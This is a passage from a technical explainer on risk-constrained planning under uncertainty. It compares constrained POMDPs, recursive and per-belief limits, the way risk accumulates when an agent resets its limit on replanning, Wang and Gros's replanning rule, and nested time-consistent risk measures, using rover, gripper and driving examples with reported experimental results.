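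Chong and colleagues doubt that this answer would satisfy Haviv, because the limit in y still depends on events that can no longer happen. It can also become absurdly loose. Their example, "squander or save", concerns someone who plays a lottery and wants to limit the chance of going broke. Chow and Pavone, who attribute the example to Haviv, give a version with a 10% chance of winning and a limit of 0.3:

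| Outcome | Choice | Enjoyment | Chance of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win (10%) | Squander | 50 | 1 |
| Win (10%) | Save | 30 | 0.05 |
| Lose (90%) | Squander | 20 | 0.4 |
| Lose (90%) | Save | 10 | 0.2 |

Without randomisation, the best plan under the limit of 0.3 is to squander after a win and save after a loss. The chance of going broke is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28, and the average enjoyment is 14. The plan meets the limit even though a player who wins is certain to go broke. The formula above gives a limit of 1.2 after a win, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. If the player reconsiders after winning and applies the limit of 0.3 again, the best choice is to save.

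Chow and Pavone report that the optimal time-consistent solution is to save in both cases, which gives an enjoyment of 12. But their method passes a separate risk threshold to each outcome, and thresholds of 1 after a win and 0.2 after a loss also allow the plan worth 14. A plan can therefore be time-consistent under this method without being cautious.

If the player may choose at random, the best plan is to save after a win and to squander with a probability of about 0.64 after a loss. This makes the overall chance of going broke exactly 0.3 and raises the average enjoyment to 17.75. But when the random choice is to squander, the player goes ahead with a 40% chance of going broke. Optimal plans under a limit on expected cost often need such randomisation, which Ho and colleagues regard as another form of stochastic self-destruction. Forbidding randomisation does not solve the problem, because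 it also occurs with the rover and the squandering winner, and neither of them randomises.

Haviv proposed requiring the limit to hold with probability one along every path. This stops the winner from squandering, but it permits no policy in his original example, because the agent can't avoid chain 1. Chong and colleagues suggest imposing limits only on the consequences of decisions, which in this case means chains 2 and 3. Chain 3 is then the best choice from both x and y.

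A limit on every path is even harder to satisfy when the agent is uncertain about a hidden quantity, because the agent can rarely rule out every violation. In the earlier quadrotor example, no path to the goal could meet such a limit.

### A limit at every belief the agent can reach

The repair that Ho and colleagues propose is stricter than a limit on the average at the start but more permissive than a limit on every path. At every belief that the agent can reach, the expected cost so far plus the expected cost still to come must stay within the original limit:

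W(h_t) + γ^t V_C(b_t) ≤ d

Here h_t is the history of actions and observations up to step t, W(h_t) is the discounted cost expected from the actions already taken, and V_C(b_t) is the expected cost of the rest of the plan. Ho and colleagues call a problem with this requirement a recursively constrained POMDP, and they call a policy that satisfies it admissible. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* (2024) likewise concludes that a cumulative constraint averaged over possible observations does not ensure safety.

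A planner can apply the requirement by keeping a running bound on the cost that remains:

d(h_0) = d, and d(h_{t+1}) = (d(h_t) − C(b_t, a_t)) / γ

C(b_t, a_t) is the expected cost of action a_t under the belief b_t that the agent holds when it acts. The division by γ is needed because the starting point for discounting moves later with each step. The requirement then becomes V_C(b_t) ≤ d(h_t).

In the cave, approaching A causes no damage, so the bound at the entrance is still 5. The rover may enter A after a good reading, when the expected damage is 2, but not after a bad one, when it is 8. Given this restriction, the best plan is to commit to B at the start, without taking the reading. The repair prevents the rover from entering A after a bad reading, but in this example it lowers the reward from 12 to 10 and leaves the overall expected damage at 5.

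Requiring the limit to hold in every history makes the problem much easier to solve. If any admissible policy exists, there is an optimal one that never randomises. Suppose an agent chooses randomly between two actions. Each action leads to different histories, and the limit has to hold in all of them, so each action must be admissible separately. The agent can then always take the one with the higher reward. Under a limit that only has to hold on average, a low-risk action could compensate for a high-risk one, so randomising can help.

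Bellman's principle holds once the state includes both the belief and the remaining bound. Two agents with the same belief may act differently if one has used more of its bound, but neither needs to know what it would have done after a different reading. Ho and colleagues also prove that repeated dynamic-programming updates converge to the optimal reward, provided the starting values correctly separate situations with an admissible continuation from those without one.

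The running bound counts the damage or risk expected from each action when the agent took it, and doesn't revise that amount when the agent later learns more about the constraint. Suppose a rover with a damage limit of 5 crosses ground with an expected damage of 2, then learns that the ground was rocky, so the actual damage was 10. Without discounting, the bound still shows 3 remaining. The bound can also be too strict. At the shelf, the first 3 mm would still count as 3 percentage points of risk even after the arm had learned that it didn't touch anything.

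### What the experiments measured

Ho and colleagues' algorithm, ARCS (Admissibility Recursively Constrained Search), builds a tree of possible histories. Each node stores a belief, the remaining bound, and upper and lower estimates of future reward and cost. The algorithm repeatedly extends the tree, updates the estimates from the leaves back to the root, and removes branches that can't belong to the best admissible policy.

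Because the tree is finite, ARCS needs a guarantee for what happens beyond it. It first computes a policy that keeps costs low, then works out how many steps of that policy fit within the bound at each leaf. For example, if each step costs at most 0.2, the remaining bound is 1 and γ is 0.95, at least five steps fit. The algorithm stops when the guarantee extends indefinitely and the reward is within a chosen margin of the optimum, which may never happen for some problems.

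Ho and colleagues compared ARCS with CGCP, an algorithm that finds near-optimal plans under a limit imposed only at the start. They also tested CGCP-CL, which solves the problem again at every step using the current belief and the remaining bound. Besides the cave example, their tests included:

- **Tunnels**, where three tunnels offer rewards of 2, 1.5 and 0.5 and contain rocks with probabilities of 80%, 40% and 0.
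- **RockSample**, a standard benchmark in which a rover uses noisy readings to decide which rocks to sample.

CGCP and ARCS were simulated 1,000 times on each problem, and CGCP-CL 100 times. The violation rate is the share of runs in which the remaining bound d(h_t) becomes negative.

| Problem and limit | Method | Violation rate | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave example, 5 | CGCP | 0.51 | 12.00 | 5.19 |
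| | CGCP-CL | 0.00 | 6.12 | 3.25 |
| | ARCS | 0.00 | 10.00 | 5.00 |
| Tunnels, 1 | CGCP | 0.50 | 1.61 | 1.01 |
| | CGCP-CL | 0.31 | 1.22 | 0.68 |
| | ARCS | 0.00 | 1.03 | 0.44 |
| RockSample(4,4), 1 | CGCP | 0.51 | 10.43 | 0.51 |
| | CGCP-CL | 0.78 | 1.68 | 0.72 |
| | ARCS | 0.00 | 6.52 | 0.52 |
| RockSample(5,7), 1 | CGCP | 0.41 | 11.98 | 1.00 |
| | CGCP-CL | 0.18 | 9.64 | 0.99 |
| | ARCS | 0.00 | 11.77 | 0.95 |
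| RockSample(7,8), 1 | CGCP | 0.36 | 10.78 | 0.95 |
| | CGCP-CL | 0.20 | 11.17 | 0.93 |
| | ARCS | 0.00 | 6.61 | 0.96 |

The violation rate measures how often the agent's expected costs, as assessed when it acts, exceed the limit, not how often the rover hits a rock. CGCP was not designed to prevent such violations, whereas any admissible policy has a rate of zero by definition. The informative result is that CGCP exceeds the limit in more than a third of runs on every problem in the table. In Tunnels, it entered the most dangerous tunnel 51% of the time even after a reading that indicated rocks, while ARCS never entered it.

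In Ho and colleagues' results, replanning raised the violation rate on RockSample(4,4) from 0.51 to 0.78, an exception to their statement that it lowers the rate, though not to zero. The reward also fell from 10.43 to 1.68, and the average cost increased. With 100 runs, chance is unlikely to explain a difference of that size. The violation rate also rose from 0.67 to 0.76 on a version of the Tiger problem with a limit of 1.5, but that could be noise.

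The paper doesn't explain the RockSample result, but the method allows it. CGCP-CL keeps track of the remaining bound, but each new plan has to meet it only on average over future readings. After a bad reading, every available action may exceed the remaining bound. Tracking the bound is not enough unless the planner also applies it to the beliefs the agent may reach later.

### What the repair costs

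An admissible policy also meets the original limit at the start, so the best admissible policy can't earn more reward than the best policy under that limit alone. In the table, ARCS earned 17% less than CGCP in the cave, 36% less in Tunnels, and 37%, 2% and 39% less in the three RockSample problems.

Some of the loss may come from the algorithm instead of the stricter limit. Ho and colleagues checked this by raising the limit to 1,000, which makes every policy admissible. ARCS then matched an unconstrained planner in the cave, in Tunnels and on RockSample(4,4), so the losses there probably come from the stricter limit. On RockSample(5,7), it earned a reward of only 14.9, compared with 23.9 for the unconstrained planner. ARCS evidently has difficulty searching larger problems, so the limit may explain little of its loss on RockSample(7,8).

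The stricter limit can also leave much of the allowance unused, because low costs after good readings no longer offset higher costs after bad ones. In Tunnels, the average cost under ARCS was 0.44, less than half the limit.

A more serious difficulty arises when a bad reading leaves no admissible action. If its model is right, an agent following an admissible policy never reaches this situation, because the policy avoids every action that could lead there. But that can rule out actions with very little risk. Suppose that approaching a passage has a 1% chance of producing a reading after which even the lowest-cost way forward has an expected cost of 6, and that after any other reading the cost is 0.1. The expected cost of approaching is about 0.16, far below a limit of 5, yet the recursive limit forbids it. If every available route could produce such a reading, no admissible policy exists.

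When ARCS finds no admissible action at a node, it selects the action with the lowest expected cost and records that the guarantee no longer holds. An agent could reach such a node if the search stopped before finding an admissible policy, or if the true constraint was not among the candidates, as when the arm at the shelf hit an unmodelled box. Minimising cost is a sensible fallback, but it ignores the task even when the agent is only slightly over its limit.

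The designer can relax the requirement by imposing it only for the first k steps. With k = 1, the limit applies only at the start. Ho and colleagues' theorems and algorithm cover the case in which the limit applies at every step.

### Limits that start afresh

Limits evaluated only from the start are still in use. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) turns a partially observed problem into a fully observed one by treating each history as a state, but it evaluates reward and cost only from the initial distribution.

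*Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) instead limits the expected future cost after every reachable history. The agent observes the state fully, and the limit depends on the current state but does not shrink as the agent incurs costs. Gan and Mandal reason that a robot that reaches a crowded area should keep its future risk of collision acceptable from there, whatever happened earlier.

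Even with full observation, the agent has to remember how it reached its current state. In one example, the process starts in either of two states with equal probability and then moves to a third, where the agent can take a zero-cost action or one with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. The limit on future cost is 0 from the first starting state and 1 from the other two states. An agent that considers only its current state must always take the zero-cost action, because it might have come from the first starting state. An agent that remembers where it started can take the reward whenever it came from the second starting state, which is half the time.

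Gan and Mandal prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy without memory is NP-hard, so an efficient algorithm is unlikely to exist. Allowing the agent to use its whole history makes the problem easier. Their algorithm computes, for each state, which combinations of expected reward and expected cost are achievable. It starts with a set large enough to contain all of them and removes those that no permitted continuation can support. During the episode, the agent carries one such combination as its target and updates it at each step, so it needs to remember only two numbers. For a fixed discount factor, the algorithm finds a policy in polynomial time whose reward is close to the optimum and which exceeds each limit by at most a chosen margin. If no policy meets the limits exactly, the algorithm may report this.

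In the cave, a limit of 5 at every belief would have the same effect as Ho and colleagues' rule, because the rover reaches the entrance undamaged. The two rules differ once the agent has incurred costs. Without discounting, an agent that has used 4 of its 5 can plan for an expected cost of only 1 more under Ho and colleagues' rule, but for another 5 under Gan and Mandal's.

Gan and Mandal's policy has to satisfy the original limit and all of the later ones from the outset, so the expected cost of the whole episode stays within the original limit. An agent that resets its limit whenever it replans may instead have chosen its first action assuming it would behave differently later, as the replanning rover did when it approached tunnel A.

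## When replanning uses up the original safety margin

An agent that resets its risk limit whenever it replans can take far more risk over an episode than the designer accepted, even if its posterior is correct at every step and every plan meets the limit. The excess depends on whether the agent took any risk before replanning and whether the new plan exposes it to anything it hasn't already survived.

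In a simple example, a constraint parameter θ is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. At each of ten steps, the agent chooses a level, such as how hard a gripper squeezes a part of unknown strength. It breaks the constraint if the level exceeds θ, and it notices a violation immediately. The designer allows a violation probability δ of 0.05 for the ten steps together. At the start, a level of x breaks the constraint with probability x, so the agent can begin at 0.05.

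### The probability of a violation does not drift

Suppose that the agent follows one plan throughout, including any contingencies in it. Let A be the event that it breaks the constraint at some point in the episode, past steps included, and let h_t be everything it has seen up to step t. The conditional probability of a violation over the whole episode is

M_t = Pr(A | h_t)

Each observation changes M_t, but its possible next values average out to its present value:

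E(M_{t+1} | h_t) = Σ p(h_{t+1} | h_t) Pr(A | h_{t+1}) = Pr(A | h_t) = M_t

The sum runs over everything the agent might see next, and the second equality is the tower rule. A quantity with this property is a martingale.

If the agent plans to stay at 0.05, M starts at 5%. After the first step, M is 100% with probability 0.05 and zero with probability 0.95, so its average is still 5%. An agent still operating after that step has seen only the fall from 5% to zero, which looks like an unused allowance. But that fall only offsets the rise to 100% among the agents that failed.

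When an agent swaps one plan for another at step k, M_k jumps from the old plan's probability of a violation to the new plan's. Between swaps it doesn't drift. The total risk is therefore the risk of the first plan plus the average of all the jumps:

Pr(A) = M_0 + Σ E{ Pr(A | h_k, new plan) − Pr(A | h_k, old plan) }

Replanning thus uses up the margin only if the new plans are riskier, on average, than what was left of the plans they replaced.

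### Updates that come before any risk

If the agent takes no risk until it has seen some evidence z, and then picks a plan with a conditional risk of at most δ, the total risk is

Σ p(z) Pr(A | z) ≤ Σ p(z) δ = δ

The agent may choose a completely different plan after each possible reading. It may also update many times, as long as it takes no risk before the last update. Replanning in this situation keeps the risk within the original limit. CVaR doesn't guarantee this, because a plan can meet a CVaR limit after every reading but exceed it when evaluated before the reading.

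Suppose a sensor reveals, before the first step, whether θ is above or below 0.5. If θ is below 0.5, the agent can choose a level of 0.025, which has a risk of 0.025/0.5 = 5%. If θ is above 0.5, the agent can choose 0.525, again with a risk of 5%. The total risk is 5%, as it was without the sensor, but the average level rises from 0.05 to 0.275.

*A Bayesian Framework for Safe Optimal Control of Unknown Systems* (Lefringhausen, Daniels and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case, in which a controller is tested on a simulated tomato farm. The controller didn't know six parameters of the crop's growth, and it had to reach a minimum yield on day 100 with a probability of at least 95%. From day 75 it updated its posterior and replanned every five days, allowing the full 5% risk of failure each time. Because the constraint applies only to the harvest, none of these plans risked violating it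 before the next update.

In 155 of 200 simulated runs, the controller found an initial plan that it could certify as meeting the limit. None of those runs missed the target, with or without replanning. At 95% confidence, this result is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.9%. Replanning also reduced the median cost from 24% to 14% above that of a planner with perfect foresight.

Lefringhausen and colleagues warn that guaranteeing each plan separately does not guarantee the whole run, and they suggest that a designer who needs a guarantee for the whole run divide the allowance among the plans. On the farm this division would be unnecessary because the last plan's guarantee covers the only moment that matters, except in the two runs where the controller failed to certify a later plan.

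The converse is false because, as in the cave, a plan can meet the limit overall and still exceed it after some readings. *Provably Safe Robot Navigation with Obstacle Uncertainty* (Axelrod, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2017) therefore requires the limit to hold under every sequence of observations.

### Resetting the limit after each safe step

The result changes if the agent takes risk first. Suppose it spends the first step at 0.05 and nothing breaks. It now knows θ lies between 0.05 and 1, so staying at 0.05 carries no further risk. If it resets its limit, it can take a new 5% risk, which allows a level of 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0975. If it keeps resetting the limit after each safe step, it reaches a level of 1 − 0.95^n after n steps.

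The total risk up to any step is the highest level tried so far, because the agent has broken the constraint by then if and only if θ is below that level. The table compares the resetting agent with one that stays at 0.05 and one that spreads the 5% evenly over the ten steps.

| Step | Stay at 0.05 | Reset the limit to 5% | Spread 5% over ten steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.005 |
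| 2 | 0.050 | 0.098 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.050 | 0.226 | 0.025 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.401 | 0.050 |

By the tenth step, the resetting agent has a total risk of 40.1%, eight times the allowance, although every plan met the 5% limit. Out of 1,000 such agents, each with its own θ, about 50 would fail at the first step and 48 at the second, with a total of 401 failures by the tenth. The survivors make no error of inference, since each correctly calculates that its next step has a 5% risk. Each replan replaces a plan that has no remaining risk with one that has a 5% risk, so it adds failures among 5% of the agents that are still safe. Checking each plan individually does not reveal this accumulation.

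The general bound follows from multiplying the chances of survival. Let q_k be the probability of a violation between adopting plan k and adopting the next one, given no violation so far. The formula for the risk of a policy in *Bi-directional Value Learning for Risk-aware Planning Under Uncertainty* (2019) has the same form:

Pr(A) = 1 − E{ (1 − q_1)(1 − q_2) … (1 − q_n) }

If each plan's total risk is at most δ, the part the agent takes before replanning is also at most δ. The total risk over n plans, counting the first, is then at most 1 − (1 − δ)^n, which is close to nδ when δ is small. The agent in the example reaches this bound because it takes all of each plan's risk immediately.

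*Planning on a (Risk) Budget* (Huang, Huang et al., 2021) shows the same effect with a racing car and two sharp curves. The car has a 10% chance of crashing if it takes the first curve at 100 mph or the second at 90 mph, and no chance of crashing on either at 70 mph. With a risk limit of 10%, the fastest plan is to take the first curve at 100 mph and the second at 70 mph. If the car survives the first curve and then replans with the full 10%, it takes the second at 90 mph. The total risk is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The driver learns nothing about the second curve from the first, so resetting the limit causes the excess risk even without an unknown constraint.

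Planning only a short way ahead can make the excess larger. Suppose the mission has T steps, each plan covers the next N of them, and each plan gets a proportional share, δN/T, of the allowance δ. A plan may use its whole share in its first step, after which the agent replans with another full share. Huang and colleagues show that the mission's total risk can then reach δN. For example, with an allowance of 1%, 100 steps and plans that cover ten steps, each plan has a limit of 0.1%, but the mission can have a risk of up to 10%.

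The example from Axelrod and colleagues is closest to a constraint that the agent is still learning, because the obstacles are fixed but the robot is uncertain where they are. The robot begins with a path that has a 0.3 probability of collision, most of it from the first obstacle. After passing that obstacle safely, it switches to a path that again keeps the probability just within 0.3. Under this policy, the robot collides with probability 0.51 (1 − 0.7²). It doesn't need a new measurement to justify the switch, since the absence of a collision is evidence.

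Resetting the limit may cause little harm if an episode contains only one dangerous moment. Huang and colleagues simulated a vehicle meeting another at a T-junction in a trailer yard, with a 1% limit on the probability of collision. A controller that reset its limit at every step collided in 0.1% of 1,000 trials. It also planned as though it would receive no further observations, which made it cautious. They note that this scenario contained a single risky event, so it could not produce the accumulation seen on the racetrack.

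### Repeating an action that has proved safe

An agent that stays at 0.05 for ten steps has a total risk of 5%, the same as for one step. After the first safe step, it knows that θ is at least 0.05, so staying at that level cannot break the constraint. It could replan a hundred times without adding any risk, provided that it always chose a level of 0.05 or less. The agent uses up its margin only when it moves to a level higher than any it has already tried, however often it replans.

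If each step instead had its own independent 5% chance of a violation, as it might if the danger came from gusts of wind, ten steps would have a total risk of 40.1%, the same as the resetting agent's. The two kinds of uncertainty look the same in a single-step risk assessment, so a designer has to know which one applies before deciding how much risk repeating an action adds.

The saving depends on three conditions. First, θ must not change, so the saving wouldn't apply to a part that weakens each time the gripper squeezes it. Second, the same action must have the same effect every time. If the gripper's motor is noisy, a commanded level of 0.05 might produce 0.048 once and 0.053 the next time, and only the levels actually reached have proved safe. Third, the agent must be able to tell that it hasn't broken the constraint. If the constraint is the unstated preference of someone who is out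 of the room, ten steps without a complaint are weak evidence that the agent has respected it.

### Inheriting the allowance

Instead of resetting its limit, an agent can inherit what remains of the old one. The calculation starts from a recursion for the total risk of a plan, which *Dual Formulation for Chance Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path* (2023) derives for fully observed states. If the current step has a risk of r, then

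total risk = r + (1 − r) × (average later risk, given that this step is safe)

Setting the total equal to δ and solving for the later risk gives the allowance that remains after a safe step:

(δ − r) / (1 − r)

This is slightly more than δ − r, because only the agents that survive the step use it. At the shelf, the first 3 mm had a risk of 3%, so simple subtraction left 2% and allowed the arm to reach 4.94 mm. The exact remainder is 0.02/0.97, or about 2.06%, which allows 5 mm, the depth in the original plan. The planning algorithm *Vulcan* (2018) makes a related correction. It assigns zero risk to histories that have already failed and scales up the risk of the safe ones so that the average over all histories remains correct. For one step with a risk of 5%, the safe history would have a risk of 0.05/0.95, or about 5.26%.

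For the agent with the unknown level, this remainder is zero after one step at 0.05. The agent can never go higher, however long it survives there, because surviving at 0.05 gives it no information about which values above 0.05 are dangerous. It could only find out by trying a higher level, which would require an allowance it no longer has.

The agent could instead spread its 5% risk allowance evenly over the ten steps. The risk p at each step must then satisfy (1 − p)^10 = 0.95, so p is about 0.51%. The agent's level rises from 0.005 at the first step to 0.05 at the last, averaging 0.028. An agent that goes straight to 0.05 takes the same total risk and operates at a higher level at every step before the last. Spreading the risk only makes sense if the agent has a reason to save some for later, such as a more valuable task at the end or a sensor reading that will show where risk is worth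 taking.

Huang and colleagues built a controller that starts with a risk budget and deducts the risk of each action as it takes it, including the risk of an emergency stop immediately afterwards. They prove that the total risk stays within the budget plus any regular top-ups the designer allows. At the simulated T-junction, this controller collided in 1.0% of trials, matching the 1% limit, and its average cost was slightly lower than that of the cautious controller that reset its limit.

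Axelrod and colleagues impose a running bound like Ho and colleagues' on the robot's current trajectory. They prove that this bound is stricter than limiting the total risk under every sequence of observations. The two requirements are equivalent if an adversary can cut off the robot's observations at any time, because the robot then can't count on information it expects to receive later.

Both methods need a fallback that fits within the remaining allowance. Huang and colleagues use stopping the vehicle as the fallback, and they define a stationary vehicle as safe. A robot holding a heavy object over an uncertain support may not have an equivalent fallback.

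### A floor under the safety of each new plan

Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, propose a rule that always leaves the agent with a permitted plan. They study predictive controllers, which plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and plan again. They place a limit on the probability that the system stays within a safe region for the entire mission.

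Many controllers use limits weaker than a mission-wide one. *Solving Mission-Wide Chance-Constrained Optimal Control Using Dynamic Programming* (2022) distinguishes limits on the probability of violating one constraint at one step, any constraint at one step (stage-wise), and any constraint at any step (mission-wide). A system can satisfy a stage-wise limit at every step and still have a low chance of completing its mission safely. Authors use the term "joint chance constraint" for both stage-wise and mission-wide limits.

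Stage-wise limits can enforce a mission-wide limit, but this can be very conservative. Wang and Gros calculate that if the guarantee comes from adding up the stage-wise risks, a mission-wide safety probability of S over N steps requires each step to be safe with a probability of at least (N − 1 + S)/N. For 95% safety over ten steps, this is 99.5%. The agent that stays at 0.05 would fail this test, because each of its ten steps has a 5% risk as seen from the start, which adds up to 50%. Its true total risk is 5%, because all ten violations would have the same cause.

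Wang and Gros first show that the remaining probability of safety is conserved in expectation if the controller keeps to its original plan. Let R_k be the probability that the rest of the mission is safe given the state at step k, or zero if a violation has already occurred. The probability that the whole mission is safe is then E(R_k) for every k. This is the martingale property again, with R_k = 1 − M_k. In any particular mission, R_k can fall well below the original threshold, so Wang and Gros interpret the result as a statement about the share of missions that succeed.

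Their rule for replanning builds on this. Suppose the first plan has a mission-wide safety of at least S_0. At each later step k, the controller evaluates the old plan from the current state and requires the new plan to keep at least a factor γ_k of its safety, where γ_k is at most 1:

safety of the new plan ≥ γ_k × current safety of the old plan

The overall safety of the mission, with all the replanning included, is then at least

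S_0 × γ_1 × γ_2 × … × γ_{N−1}

For the proof, let V_k be the probability of completing the mission safely if the controller replans up to and including step k and then follows its latest plan to the end. V_0 is at least S_0. V_k and V_{k−1} differ only in which plan the controller follows from step k onwards. Histories that already contain a violation contribute zero to both probabilities. In all other histories, the rule makes the new plan's safety at least γ_k times the old plan's. Averaging over all histories gives V_k ≥ γ_k V_{k−1}, and applying this at every step gives the product.

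With S_0 = 0.95 and nine factors of 0.99, the guarantee is 0.95 × 0.99⁹ = 0.868. Giving up 1% of the remaining safety at each of nine replans raises the permitted risk from 5% to 13.2%. The agent with the unknown level can reach this bound exactly. It starts at 0.05, takes a new 1% risk after each safe step and ends at a level of 0.132. To guarantee 95% overall, the designer has to choose factors closer to 1, because nine factors of 0.99 would reduce even a perfectly safe first plan to 91.4%. With nine factors of 0.998, a first plan that is 96.7% safe is enough.

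The controller can always satisfy the rule by keeping its old plan, because that plan's safety is at least γ_k times itself, however low it has become. Most controllers that apply a fixed limit at every step lack this property, since a bad enough observation can leave them with no plan that meets the limit. The argument covers only the probability constraint itself, so a solver that replaces it with a stricter approximation might still fail to find a plan.

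### From random disturbances to an unknown constraint

Wang and Gros assume that the controller observes the full state and knows both the safe region and the distribution of the random disturbances, but the proof relies only on the tower rule, which also holds when the agent is uncertain about θ. The agent must evaluate both plans from the pair of physical state and posterior, and the posterior must account for the fact that no violation has occurred so far.

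If the agent can't tell whether it has already broken the constraint, it should compare the two plans by the probability that the whole episode, including the past, is safe. The proof then works the same way.

When the uncertainty comes from fresh disturbances in every mission, a 95% guarantee implies that about 95% or more of a long series of missions will succeed. But a constraint parameter may stay the same from one mission to the next. In that case, an agent that restarts at 0.05 each time will fail in every mission if θ is below 0.05 and in none if θ is above it. The 95% then describes a large set of agents whose values of θ are distributed as in b_0, and it is only as reliable as b_0.

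Wang and Gros tested their rule in a simulation with random disturbances. The controller had to bring a system with two state variables, which behave like a position and a speed, from −8 to 0 in 11 steps without leaving a rectangular safe region. With S_0 = 0.98 and ten factors of 0.99, the guaranteed probability of success was 88.63%. Of 100,000 simulated missions, 99.88% succeeded.

The gap is large because the controller samples many possible sequences of disturbances and looks for a plan that is safe in all of them, instead of calculating a probability. The formula for the number of samples requires about 2,500 for the first plan, and a plan that is safe in all of them usually has well over a 98% chance of being safe. The controller therefore used only about a hundredth of the risk that the guarantee permits. The simulation is consistent with the theorem but hardly tests it, and it included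 no comparison with a controller that reset its limit.

### Good news and bad news

The sensor that indicates whether θ is above or below 0.5 also shows how this rule differs from a limit at every posterior. Suppose the agent plans to stay at 0.05 and the reading arrives before the first step. With a factor of 1, the new plan must be at least as safe as the old one.

| Reading | Old plan's risk after the reading | Highest level with a 5% limit at every posterior | Highest level under Wang and Gros's rule |
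|---|---|---|---|
| θ is below 0.5 | 10% | 0.025 (risk 5%) | 0.05 (risk 10%) |
| θ is above 0.5 | 0 | 0.525 (risk 5%) | 0.5 (no risk) |

Both approaches have a total risk of 5% and an average level of 0.275, but they distribute the risk differently. After good news, the old plan has no risk, so Wang and Gros's rule lets the agent raise its level from 0.05 to 0.5 only if it adds none. After bad news, the old plan has a 10% risk, so the agent may continue with that much. The limit shifts in the same direction as it did for the rover's original plan in the cave.

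At the shelf, the rule would let the arm continue to 5 mm even after the camera had ruled out every edge beyond 20 mm, although the risk would then be about 12%. The rule also allows a safer plan, but an agent that gains from going deeper has no reason to choose one.

Bartos, Didier and colleagues (2025), in *Stochastic MPC with Online-optimized Policies and Closed-loop Guarantees*, take a similar approach to limits on individual steps. At each replan, their controller requires the new plan to be at least as likely to meet each constraint as the old plan now is. The original probabilities still hold on average over the disturbances, as they do under Wang and Gros's rule with a factor of 1. Their proof is for linear systems with Gaussian disturbances.

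Fiacchini, Mammarella and Dabbene (2025), in *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires*, object to guarantees that hold only when judged from the start. They argue that a low probability of a puncture at the beginning of a journey is no use to a driver who now has a flat tyre. They mainly criticise controllers that respond to a bad measurement by planning from a fictitious state in which the problem is still feasible. Wang and Gros evaluate the old plan from the actual state, but they accept the resulting drop in safety as the new standard, and the objection applies to that too.

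When no plan satisfies the constraint with the required probability, given the measured state, Fiacchini and colleagues prefer to keep that probability fixed and enlarge the permitted region as little as possible. This can work for a building's comfort range, where a slightly higher temperature is tolerable. It makes little sense for a shelf edge or the strength of a part, because the designer can't move the point where damage occurs. For constraints like these, the agent has to relax the probability instead, an alternative that Fiacchini and colleagues also discuss.

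A designer could also combine the two requirements by requiring each new plan to be at least as safe as the old one and, whenever possible, to have a risk of at most 5% at the current posterior. In the sensor example, the agent would choose 0.025 after the bad reading and 0.5 after the good one. Its total risk would be 2.5%, half the allowance, and its average level would fall only from 0.275 to 0.2625. If no plan met the 5% limit after a bad reading, the agent could still follow the old plan.

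## Nested risk measures over the sequence of posteriors

Wang and Gros's rule keeps successive plans consistent by comparing each new plan with the old one. Another fix is to change the risk measure so that the rest of the agent's plan is still optimal when the agent solves its problem again after an observation. The agent then no longer minimises or limits the designer's original measure, and the new measure can be much higher or lower than the original.

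### Working backwards from the last step

The construction starts from a one-step conditional measure, ρ_t. This takes a quantity that the agent will know at step t + 1 and turns it into a single number at step t, using only what the agent knows by then. The CVaR of the next step's cost under the current posterior is an example. To measure the risk of a whole episode, one applies ρ to the last cost, adds the cost of the step before, applies ρ again, and continues back to the start:

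R_T = c_T, and R_t = c_t + ρ_t(R_{t+1})

Here c_t is the cost at step t and R_t is the risk of all costs from step t onwards. In the earlier sensor example, R is 1 after the bad reading and 0 after the good one. Applying CVaR again to these two values gives a risk of 1 at the start, compared with a static CVaR of 0.5.

In 2010, Andrzej Ruszczyński proved that every time-consistent risk measure must have this form, under three conditions. Ruszczyński and Zhang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Markov Risk Measures and Multipattern Risk Approximation*, state them for measures that assign a risk to a stream of costs at every step:

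- A stream of zeros has zero risk.
- A stream that costs at least as much as another at every step, whatever happens, has at least as much risk.
- The current cost, which the agent already knows, adds to the risk one for one.

The proof compares two streams of costs. The first is arbitrary, and R is its risk at the next step. The second has the same current cost, then a cost of R, then nothing. By the first and third conditions, the second stream also has a risk of R at the next step. The two streams therefore have equal risk after every observation, so a time-consistent measure, whose later rankings never contradict its earlier ones, must rank them equally now. Later costs thus affect the present risk only through R, and the one-step measure is the function that connects R to the present risk.

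Singh, Chow and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework for Time-Consistent, Risk-Sensitive Model Predictive Control*, give the converse, that any sequence of coherent one-step measures applied in this way is time-consistent. They consider consistency a sensible requirement for automatic controllers, even though people may not satisfy it. But coherence is not essential. *Iterated risk measures for risk-sensitive Markov decision processes with discounted cost* (2012) points out that without discounting, dynamic programming works even if doubling a loss does not double its risk. *Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Convex Risk Measures* (2021) uses the same recursion for the wider class of convex measures.

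The nested form restores Bellman's equation because lowering the risk after one observation can never raise the risk before it. The agent can therefore work out its best action at each later point separately, which the rover in the cave could not do. If the one-step measure depends on the history only through the current state x, the lowest achievable risk satisfies

V_t(x) = min over actions a of { c(x, a) + ρ(V_{t+1}(x′)) }

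where x′ is the next state. Ruszczyński introduced such Markov risk measures as a modelling choice. *Process-Based Risk Measures and Risk-Averse Control of Discrete-Time Systems* (2014) concedes that the original construction "appeared somewhat arbitrary" and derives the equations in a more general setting. The state also stays smaller than it would under a static measure. To minimise static risk by dynamic programming, one has to add the costs incurred so far to the state, as the course notes *DP for dynamic risk measures* explain.

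### Distributions that recombine

A coherent one-step measure is the highest expected value under any distribution in some set of distributions for the next step. A nested measure is therefore the highest expected value under any distribution for the whole episode that one can build by choosing from the one-step sets separately after each history. The set of these whole-episode distributions is called rectangular. Rectangularity is the same property as stability under pasting, which Artzner and colleagues showed to be equivalent to time consistency. *Tight Approximations of Dynamic Risk Measures* (Iancu, Petrik and Subramanian, 2011) traces the construction to several sources, including work in economics by Epstein and Schneider in 2003.

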